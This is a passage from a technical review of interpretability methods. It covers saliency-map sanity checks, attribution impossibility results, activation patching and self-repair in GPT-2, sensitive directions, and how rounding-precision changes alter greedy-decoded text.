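Srinivas and Fleuret also alter the gradient of the loss, which does not have this loophole. They add a small, fast ripple to the loss, ε sin(mx), which is similar to the tent map but smooth. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 1,000.

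Both are artificial, and gradients in ordinary trained networks often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this happens because the logits also encode, as a by-product of training, how typical an image is of each class. To test this, they trained image classifiers with penalties that strengthened or weakened this encoding, and ranked pixels by gradient. They then replaced the pixels ranked least important and recorded accuracy. Gradients from the classifiers with the strengthened encoding identified unimportant pixels best. They even identified the standard classifier's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the penalties also made the networks smoother.

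### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't require knowing which feature the network uses. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise the training images and could only guess on new ones.

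Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With signs included, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately, but with absolute values the bird in the photograph remained recognisable.

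Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to how people used the randomisation test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they proved that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two unrelated noise patterns are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Noisy methods therefore score well, and gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation and LRP predicted the effect on the output much better than gradients did, although gradients had scored better on the randomisation test.

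They also question whether the maps should change completely. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no weights in the upper layers can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization of the upper layers. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments put two objects, such as a digit and a shape, in the same image and trained a separate network to identify each one. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test.

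Failing the test is a reason to doubt an attribution method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method works. A chaotic network's gradients would probably pass easily, because almost any change to the weights would change the gradients drastically. They would depend on the weights but still show nothing about which inputs the network needs.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test removes the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

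In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to solve this. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a uniform colour in both the training and the test images, then trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with blank patches, if it still performs badly, the pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image lacks. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only some methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image did clearly better than random.

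Yao Rong and colleagues found in 2022 that this test is flawed because the outline of the removed region can reveal the class. If a method blanks out exactly the pixels of a bird, the new network can recognise the bird-shaped hole, and its accuracy stays high because the method found the right pixels.

Retraining can also hide a network's reliance on a redundant pixel. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and that the original network uses only the first. Replacing the first pixel with a random value ruins the original network's accuracy, so that network relies on it completely. But a network retrained on the altered images can use the second pixel and perform just as well. Retraining therefore measures only whether the task requires the first pixel.

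### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can be useless for inferring how a model responds to a feature. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

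A user might use attribution scores to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising a loan applicant's income would raise or lower the model's output. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, its worst-case rate of correct detections is no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, so in the worst case the rule does no better than random guessing.

When a model has a single input, completeness means that the input's score must equal the model's output there minus its output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and two models both output 0 there. The first rises steadily to 1 at x = 2 and keeps rising. The second rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 2. At x = 2, x scores 1 in both models, but increasing it slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof extends this construction to any number of inputs by keeping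 the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing it further away to produce any desired score.

Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case, both at predicting whether the output would rise and at finding the features the output was most sensitive to. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on images.

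Plain gradients escape the theorem when the question concerns sufficiently small changes, because that is what a gradient measures. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. If the model's slope never exceeds L, then n random queries over a range of width δ detect a response of size ε with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. With L = 10,486, the slope in the tent-map example, 90% takes about 60,000 queries, since a steep function can hide its whole response in a narrow spike. The tent map itself would take far fewer, because its response is spread over the entire range.

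Later papers dispute how much the theorem proves. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it assumes complicated functions and offers only a negative result, and proposes scoring groups of correlated features together. The objection about complicated functions seems overstated, because the construction needs only a couple of straight pieces away from the input. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) trace the result to overly general assumptions and consider completeness itself too restrictive. They prove that, under mild conditions, when a model is nearly linear, complete and linear methods that ignore unused features give nearly the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. This is little help with a chaotic network, which is far from linear.

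*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when many models fit the data equally well, no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging over an ensemble of models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then no longer separates features within a correlated group.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) examines what kind of response a perturbation produces, rather than scoring inputs. It takes two inputs that differ in one factor, such as the same object in front of a red or a blue wall. It blurs both or covers them with noise until they look the same, then reveals them in matching steps. At each step t, the response r(t) is the difference between the network's scores for the two inputs. The final contrast d is the last response, when both inputs are fully visible.

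DECAF sorts the responses by comparing them with d:

- If d is at least as large as a chosen threshold, responses with the same sign as d count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction.
- If d is below the threshold, all responses count as fragility.

Evidence, contradiction and fragility always add up to the total size of the response. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and one pair of images gives responses of 0.10, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.30. The average size is 0.1625, of which 0.15 is evidence and 0.0125 is contradiction. Another pair gives 0.20, −0.25, 0.19 and 0.01. The average size is the same, but all of it is fragility, because the network responded strongly to half-visible images and hardly at all to the finished ones.

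The first test used computer-generated scenes in which the experimenter can change one property at a time. The networks learned to recognise an object's shape from images in which the wall colour matched the correct answer 95% or 99% of the time, so they could rely on either. To find out which they used, Lei You reversed the link between colour and shape and measured the loss of accuracy. Across 52 snapshots from eight training runs, this loss correlated at 0.936 with the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape. This is one of the better tests in the field because it measures reliance from the networks' behaviour rather than with another attribution method. The result alone does not show that the response has to be split, since its total size might also have tracked reliance.

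A second experiment makes that comparison with 135 classifiers of forest cover, including linear models, decision trees and neural networks. Each classifier had an extra factor whose effect could persist, reverse or appear only in a different context. The table gives rank correlations with the behaviour of the trained models.

| Behaviour | Matching part of the response | Total size | Final contrast alone |
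|---|---|---|---|
| Effect persists | 0.864 (evidence) | 0.804 | 0.657 |
| Effect reverses | 0.987 (contradiction) | −0.207 | −0.001 |
| Effect appears only in the other context | 0.974 (fragility) | 0.588 | 0.148 |

Evidence performed only slightly better than total size, while contradiction and fragility performed much better. The experiment also confirms how uncertain a planted answer can be. Data designed to reverse the effect reversed it mostly in random forests and small neural networks. In the other three kinds of model, the effect disappeared.

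The largest test covered 72 classifiers of natural photographs and changed the background while keeping the object the same. For 32 of the classifiers, Lei You matched cases whose total responses differed by at most 5% but whose behaviour differed. The largest of the response's three parts agreed with an observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for magnitude alone.

That gap exaggerates the method's advantage. A single number gives no basis for choosing among three categories, so 35.0% is about what guessing would give. The 96.4% is partly a result of how the test was set up, because a case could only count as fragile behaviour if its final contrast was below 0.02, and DECAF labels every response as fragility under that same condition. The final contrast alone was also better than evidence at detecting whether a classifier relied on the background. On a scale where 0.5 is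 guessing and 1 is perfect, the final contrast scored 0.960, evidence 0.930 and total size 0.900. This is unsurprising, since the final contrast comes from the same kind of replacement that defines reliance.

Changing how the images were revealed gave a result that is more useful for judging perturbation studies. The total response was about 80% larger when the images were uncovered patch by patch than when they were gradually sharpened, although the classifiers and the finished images were the same. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. A researcher who reported only the size of the response would have measured mostly the effect of how the images were revealed.

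Lei You cautions that finding fragility does not reveal its cause, which could be unnatural intermediate images, an input close to the border between two classes, or poorly calibrated probabilities. Instability could be another cause. DECAF could also mistake instability for evidence, because even an irrelevant change can make a large difference to the output of a chaotic network. Detecting this error would require a matched control perturbation, which DECAF does not include.

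### When fragile sensitivity is real use

Sensitivity to tiny, meaningless-looking changes is not always an artefact. The best evidence for this comes from adversarial examples, inputs with a small perturbation designed to make a network give the wrong answer. People usually cannot see the perturbation, so they may mistake the network's response for a malfunction.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations that change a network's classification contain information useful for the task. They took small photographs in ten classes and perturbed each one until a trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled each image with that wrong class, although a dog labelled "cat" still looked like a dog, and trained a new network only on these images. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network was right on about 63% of ordinary photographs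 with correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

In a stricter version, every class received the label of the next class in the list. A network that learned from the visible objects would then give the wrong answer on ordinary photographs. The new network was still right on about 44% of them. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help identify their class. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the original network was sensitive to these fragile patterns because they are predictive.

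Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year with a counterexample, constructing perturbations that fooled one network but had little effect on others trained for the same task. A new network trained on images with these perturbations and the wrong labels largely failed to generalise to ordinary photographs. The perturbations exploited a peculiarity of the first network and contained little that was useful for the task. Nakkiran also trained a network to distinguish plain black images from plain white ones, with some noise and some wrong labels. Small perturbations could fool it, although the task offers no subtle patterns to learn.

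The two results are compatible, since the argument by Ilyas and colleagues requires only that some adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns. A researcher who finds that a network is sensitive to a tiny change can therefore check whether other networks respond to it similarly and whether a new network can learn the task from it. Passing both checks would show that the pattern is useful, but not how much the original network relies on it. To find that out, the researcher still has to replace the pattern in ordinary inputs and measure how much accuracy the original network loses.

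## Interventions on the internal activations of language models

An experimenter can perturb any activation inside a language model but rarely knows in advance which ones the model uses. Without a known answer to check against, the experimenter can conclude little from a perturbation until they compare its result with those of other perturbations. In one well-studied case, the result disappeared when researchers used a better comparison.

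Most of these experiments intervene on the residual stream, the running sum of each token's vector and the updates that a transformer's layers add to it. Each layer reads from and writes to this stream through attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that processes each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has 144 attention heads in 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

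### Sensitive directions and their controls

A sensitive-directions experiment replaces an activation x with x + αd, where d is a direction of length 1 and α is the distance to move along it. The model completes its computation from the changed activation, and the experimenter measures how far the probabilities of the next token have moved. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p ln(p/q)

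Here p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the push. If the push changes the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. Researchers who use this method hope that the directions with the largest effects are the ones the model uses as variables, so they too are inferring use from sensitivity.

Candidate directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable feature of the text. The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that substituting it changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving the original activation the same distance in a random direction. The autoencoder seemed to lose the information that most affected the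 model's predictions.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with a better control. Gurnee's random directions were isotropic, meaning every direction in the 768-dimensional space was equally likely, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and perturbed activations along the difference between two of them. At layer 6, this control moved the output about as far as the autoencoder's errors did. At other layers the two effects differed more, but they were generally much closer than with isotropic directions.

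So the errors seemed abnormal mainly because isotropic pushes have unusually little effect, which agrees with the finding by Ostrow and colleagues in section 2. The errors are also far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a later study, found that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the activation.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in a control that Heimersheim had used before. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had pushed one real activation towards another and found that the output changed sooner than when they pushed towards an artificial one. But the direction from a starting activation x to a target y is y − x, so each push also subtracts some of the starting activation. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, real and artificial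 directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in its result.

The comparison of different autoencoders also fits poorly with the inference from sensitivity to reliance. "End-to-end" autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. At similar sparsity, directions from the purely end-to-end version changed the output least, although their training would lead one to expect a larger effect. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these directions are more nearly isotropic, and they warn that matching the autoencoders by sparsity may be unfair.

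### Activation plateaus

The effect of a perturbation depends on its size as well as its direction. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 while keeping their length constant. When they started from a real activation, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it began to change immediately when they started from an artificial one. Researchers call the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

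In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) investigated where plateaus come from in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and moved that token's early-layer activation step by step from its value in the first text to its value in the second. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to that of the second. For others, it changed at a fairly steady rate. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the switch sharper. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The MLPs' Jacobians were largest at the switch.

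A derivative taken at a real activation can therefore badly understate how much the model uses a direction. The output may depend entirely on which plateau the activation is on, even though a small change along that direction has no effect. This is the reverse of the tent-map example in section 3, where tiny perturbations had an enormous effect for their size and larger ones had no greater effect. Near a switch between plateaus, sensitivity can be high merely because the boundary is close, as in the classifiers of section 2.

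Heimersheim and Mendel had looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. If they do, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and each active feature produces a little spurious activity along the others. A model that computes with such features needs to suppress this interference, and plateaus might be a sign of that error correction. A commenter on their post offered a simpler explanation. Similar inputs usually need similar outputs, so any model that performs well should tolerate small changes around real activations, with or without superposition. Heimersheim replied that this explains why tolerance is useful but not how the model achieves it.

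*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from autoencoder directions lack the plateaus that surround real activations. Perturbing an assembled activation may therefore show a sensitivity that the model does not have when it reads text.

### Feature directions and their mixtures

More specifically, the theory predicts that a model should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equal push spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this response exceeds a threshold. For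 each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two peak responses.

They then measured the angle for mixtures of the two directions and fitted the formula

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Here φ sets the mixture, from 0° for the first direction alone to 90° for the second alone. The plateau-breaking angles are α₁ and α₂ for the pure directions and α for the mixture. If the exponent p is 2, mixing has no effect beyond the model's sensitivity to each direction alone. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger push. For example, if each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°, an even mixture breaks it at 30° when p is 2, at about 31.5° when p is 2.3, and at 45° when p is infinite.

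The experiment compared three kinds of candidate feature directions with three controls. The candidates were contrastive directions, which are average differences in activations between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home"; directions from a sparse autoencoder; and directions from MELBO, a procedure that searches for pushes with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and "random-difference" directions.

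| Kind of direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The random-difference directions make this result convincing. Like the contrastive directions, each averages about 30 differences between real activations, so it reflects how real activations vary, but it comes from randomly paired texts that share no concept. If the model only amplified natural-looking perturbations, both kinds of direction should give the same exponent. A network that amplified everything linearly would have an exponent of 2 for any two directions whose effects do not overlap, however strong the amplification. The gap between 2.42 and 2.05 is therefore evidence that later layers treat the concept directions differently. It supports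 reading sensitivity as a sign that the model uses a direction when the controls are this closely matched.

Other checks gave consistent results. Contrastive directions gave exponents above 2 in five other models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2. In a small artificial network with known features, the true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and directions only roughly aligned with them gave 2.3 to 2.6. The contrastive directions also changed the model's text as expected. When pushed towards both poverty and femininity, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a description of a homeless woman.

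The evidence still does not show that the model relies on these directions. Nobody removed the gender direction and measured how much worse the model became at a task that needs it. The effect is also small, a degree or two in the example above. The MELBO result is weaker evidence than the others because that procedure selects directions for their large effects. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched directly for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

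### Comparing layers

If sensitivity and use went together, the layers that a disturbance changes most should also be the layers where undoing it helps most. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this in August 2026 on models that solve school maths problems but fail when the text contains typos, scanning errors or words replaced by others that sound the same. They measured three quantities at each layer:

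- Divergence is one minus the cosine of the angle between the layer's average activation for the clean text and for the corrupted text.
- Rescue is the share of failed problems that the model solves when the experimenter inserts the clean activation at that layer.
- Repair is the gain in accuracy from training a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the frozen model, in the five layers centred there.

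To check that inserting clean activations could rescue failures at all, Labiosa and colleagues also inserted them at every layer at once, and trusted only models in which this rescued at least 80% of the failures. Two of the five models in the main comparison passed, Phi-3.5 with 100% and Llama-3-8B with 90%. In these two, the further a layer's activations had diverged, the less restoring them tended to help, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88.

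These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. In Llama-3, divergence grows with depth, while rescue works best near the start, perhaps because every later layer then works from cleaner information. Any two quantities with opposite trends over depth would be strongly anti-correlated. In Phi-3.5, the negative correlation is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of divergence as largest in the early layers, since rescue also worked best there.

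Divergence also differs from sensitivity as defined in section 1, which is how much the output changes per unit of perturbation at a layer. Divergence measures how far the layer's activation has moved. The activation could move a long way in directions that have no effect on the rest of the model.

A comparison between the two models is perhaps more telling because it concerns performance directly, although it covers only two models. With three new kinds of typo, activations at the last layer diverged by 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3 and only 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 kept 87–90% of its previously correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%.

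The adapters did the most harm in early and middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, an adapter at the worst position lowered accuracy on corrupted problems by 7.8 percentage points, while one at the deepest position raised it by 0.3. In Llama-3, the deepest position raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Inserting a clean activation supplies the exact correction for one input, but an adapter has to apply the same learned correction to every input, including clean ones, and its changes disturb all later layers. The layers where restoration helps therefore aren't necessarily the ones where an engineer should train a repair.

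### Patching effects that depend on other components

The rescue test is a form of activation patching, introduced in section 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the usual procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activation with the saved value. The experimenter then checks whether the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome". Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry the difference between the prompts. The procedure does not identify components that deal with what the prompts share, such as the English language.

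Because patching inserts a value that the component really takes on another input, it comes closer to measuring reliance than an arbitrary nudge does. But it can run in two directions, and these can disagree. One can put a corrupted activation into a clean run and measure the loss, or put a clean activation into a corrupted run and measure the gain. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how the two are related:

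loss = gain + interaction

In causal analysis, the loss is called the natural indirect effect, and the gain is called the pure indirect effect. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt.

Two circuits show how large the disagreement can be. In the first, the output is 1 if both A and B are clean, and 0 otherwise. Corrupting A in a clean run lowers the output by 1, but restoring only A in a corrupted run leaves it at 0, so the interaction is 1. In the second, the output is 1 if at least one of A and B is clean. Corrupting A in a clean run changes nothing because B is still clean, while restoring A in a corrupted run raises the output by 1, so the interaction is −1. An experimenter who measured only the effect of corrupting A would call it essential in the first circuit and irrelevant in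 the second.

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. In the best-studied task, the model reads a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it must supply the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, the answer is "Mary". The measure is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Some attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. For one of them, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a gain of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which leaves a loss of 0.294. This head ranks first among all 144 by gain but twelfth by loss. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one alone gains almost nothing, because its signal is useful only when other heads act on it.

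Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction vanishes if the rest of the network is linear over the relevant range. Otherwise, its size depends on how much the component's activation differs between the two prompts, how much the activations around it differ, and how curved the network's response is. The choice of prompts therefore affects which heads look important. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the rankings of GPT-2's heads by loss and by gain had a correlation of 0.919. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in the same model and 0.15 in the next larger version of GPT-2.

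Groups of components interact too. Corrupting the 26 heads that earlier researchers identified as the circuit for this task lowered the score by 4.75 on average, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is broken. So whether the model uses those heads depends on the state of the circuit. Claims about their effect are sensitive causal claims in Woodward's sense (section 1).

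### Self-repair

Removing a component that the model uses may have little effect, because other components compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this self-repair made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that raises the score of the right answer by 1 lowers the score by only about 0.3.

In the name task, self-repair can reverse the ranking of components by importance. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the main name movers with a group of backup heads that become more active when the main ones fail. The backups seemed more important at first, because corrupting them lowered the score by 0.74, while corrupting the main group lowered it by only 0.14. The researchers then held some later components at their clean-run values so they could not compensate, and averaged over many choices of which ones to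 hold. With this method, the main group had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Holding later components fixed measures what the main group contributes when the model is intact, while letting them respond measures how much performance the model would lose without that group. The second quantity is functional reliance as defined in section 1. By that definition, a model with good backups relies little on any one head, though it may rely completely on all of them together. An experimenter should therefore test suspected substitutes as a group before concluding from a small effect that a component does not matter.

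A head labeled "backup" may not act as one, so the label needs checking. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examined four backup heads that behave much like name movers. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main group was working. A different backup head did compensate when the main group was removed, and the damage from corrupting it rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

### Dormant pathways

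Patching can also produce an effect through a route that the model does not normally use. This can happen when researchers patch only one direction within a component's activation, because the result may be a combination of values that never occurs on real text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem with a network that has one input x and three hidden units:

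hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is strongly connected to the output but is always zero.

Suppose the experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in the run on 5. The patch has this effect through two units that play no part in the normal computation, because the difference in the first unit between the two runs switches on the second.

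The output's derivative with respect to the second unit is 2, the largest of the three, but the network does not rely on that unit, because its value is always zero.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. They searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that, when patched, would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. Patching the best direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while patching the MLP's whole activation strengthened the preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights can transmit, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average, and 127.5% when that direction was reduced in the same way.

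Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also show that the test can reject a genuine pathway. In the three-unit network, the third unit alone carries the signal, yet only 20% of the effect remains when the patch keeps just the part of that unit's direction that the output weights can transmit, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even if the answer stays the same, since several components may contribute to the answer.

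The objection to the test is sound, so a large drop after the reduction does not prove that a pathway is dormant. But the reply does not refute the comparison with the whole MLP. If the MLP normally passed on the order of the names, replacing its entire activation with one from a sentence with the opposite order should have weakened the preference. It did not, so the model probably doesn't rely on this MLP for that information, even though changing one direction inside it can change the output.

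### Path patching

A patch may affect the output along many routes, since every later component takes the changed residual stream as input. Path patching restricts the change to one route. The experimenter gives the patched value of component A to a single later component, or to the output alone, and gives everything else A's original value.

Heimersheim and Nanda use this to distinguish mediation from amplification. In mediation, A affects the output only through another component, B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A and boosts its signal. (B may instead cancel part of the signal, which they call calibration.) Suppose that patching A changes the output by 3 in both cases:

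| What receives the patched value of A | Change under mediation | Change under amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 3 |
| The output only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 3 | 2 |

Ordinary patching gives the same result for both circuits, but path patching shows that in the second circuit A itself contributes 1 and B adds the other 2. Path patching thus separates a component's own contribution from what one later component does to it, whereas the growth of a difference across layers, described in section 2, combines the effects of all routes.

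The contributions add up to the total here because the example is linear. In a real model, routes can interact, so their separate effects can sum to more or less than the total. Path patching with A alone also cannot show whether B boosts A's signal in particular or any signal of similar size. The experimenter can test this by sending B a matched control perturbation, taken from another direction of natural variation. If B boosts the control just as much, its response is general amplification and provides little evidence about A.

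## Rounding errors, edits and resampling in generated text

A language model generates one token at a time and takes each new token as input, so one changed token can alter everything after it. Researchers often edit a step in a model's written reasoning, see a different answer and conclude that the step mattered. To judge such a result, they need to know how much the text would have changed after a meaningless disturbance, such as a rounding error.

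### Rounding error as a natural control

Computers store numbers with limited precision. The common formats BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but FP16 uses three more of them for significant digits, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. Switching a model from one format to the other slightly changes its activations without adding any information about the task.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two numerical formats in open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token and so involves no randomness. Repeating a run in the same format gave identical text. Switching formats changed the text for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

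A token changes when rounding lets a rival overtake the leader:

change in rival's score − change in leader's score > leader's original score − rival's original score

Switching formats changes which token scores highest if the second-best token gains more on the best one than the margin between them. Suppose the two best tokens score 10.00 and 9.98, a margin of 0.02. If the other format lowers the first score by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.015, the second token now scores higher, at 9.995 to 9.99. In TinyLlama, the smallest model, switching formats typically moved a score by about 0.026, so only near ties were at risk of being reversed.

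Du and colleagues checked this on 100 maths prompts, of which 59 gave different texts in the two formats. They measured two quantities at the step where the texts separated, or at a comparison step if they never did:

| Average at that step | Text changed | Text stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between formats in the last layer's activations | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Margin between the top two tokens | 0.039 | 5.73 |

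The error built up across the layers was about the same in both groups, but the margins differed about 150-fold. The same disturbance can therefore change one text and leave another intact. Editing a reasoning step can also flip a near tie that follows it, regardless of the step's content.

An intervention by Du and colleagues supported the role of the margin. They recalculated the token scores at higher precision only when the margin was below 0.001, about 1% of steps, and the share of identical texts rose from 41% to 63%. Recalculating at every step gave 60%, because it also disturbed steps that had been safe.

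Accumulated error still matters in some cases. Du and colleagues attribute 29 of the 59 changed texts to it because their margins were above 0.001. But that is a strict threshold for a near tie, and many of the 29 could still have been near ties relative to a typical rounding shift. The evidence is clearer for a much coarser format. When they stored the numbers in every linear layer in 8 bits, 90% of the texts changed, and correcting the final scores recovered only one percentage point.

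### Different text, same function

Generated text can change without a change in performance. The model Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of the problems in one coding benchmark. But when Du and colleagues ran the programs, the two versions both passed or both failed on 97.6% of problems. The model solved about half the problems, so the results would have agreed about 50% of the time if they were unrelated. TinyLlama's results matched on every problem, but this is weak evidence because nearly all its programs failed.

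On maths, the same 3-billion-parameter model was much less stable. It solved 19 of 100 problems in only one format, ten in FP16 and nine in BF16. These differences nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 28% in FP16 and 27% in BF16. If the results in the two formats had been unrelated, about 40 problems would have differed. For a model that solved 66% of the problems, only 2% differed between formats.

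The 19 problems show the difference between counterfactual dependence and functional reliance. Whether the model answered each one correctly depended on rounding, but replacing one format with the other raised the error rate only from 72% to 73%, a ratio of losses of about 1.01. By the measure of Fisher and colleagues in section 1, the model hardly relied on the particular rounding errors.

Rounding also changes with the hardware, because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. In BF16, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order in which they are added. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of prompts processed together).

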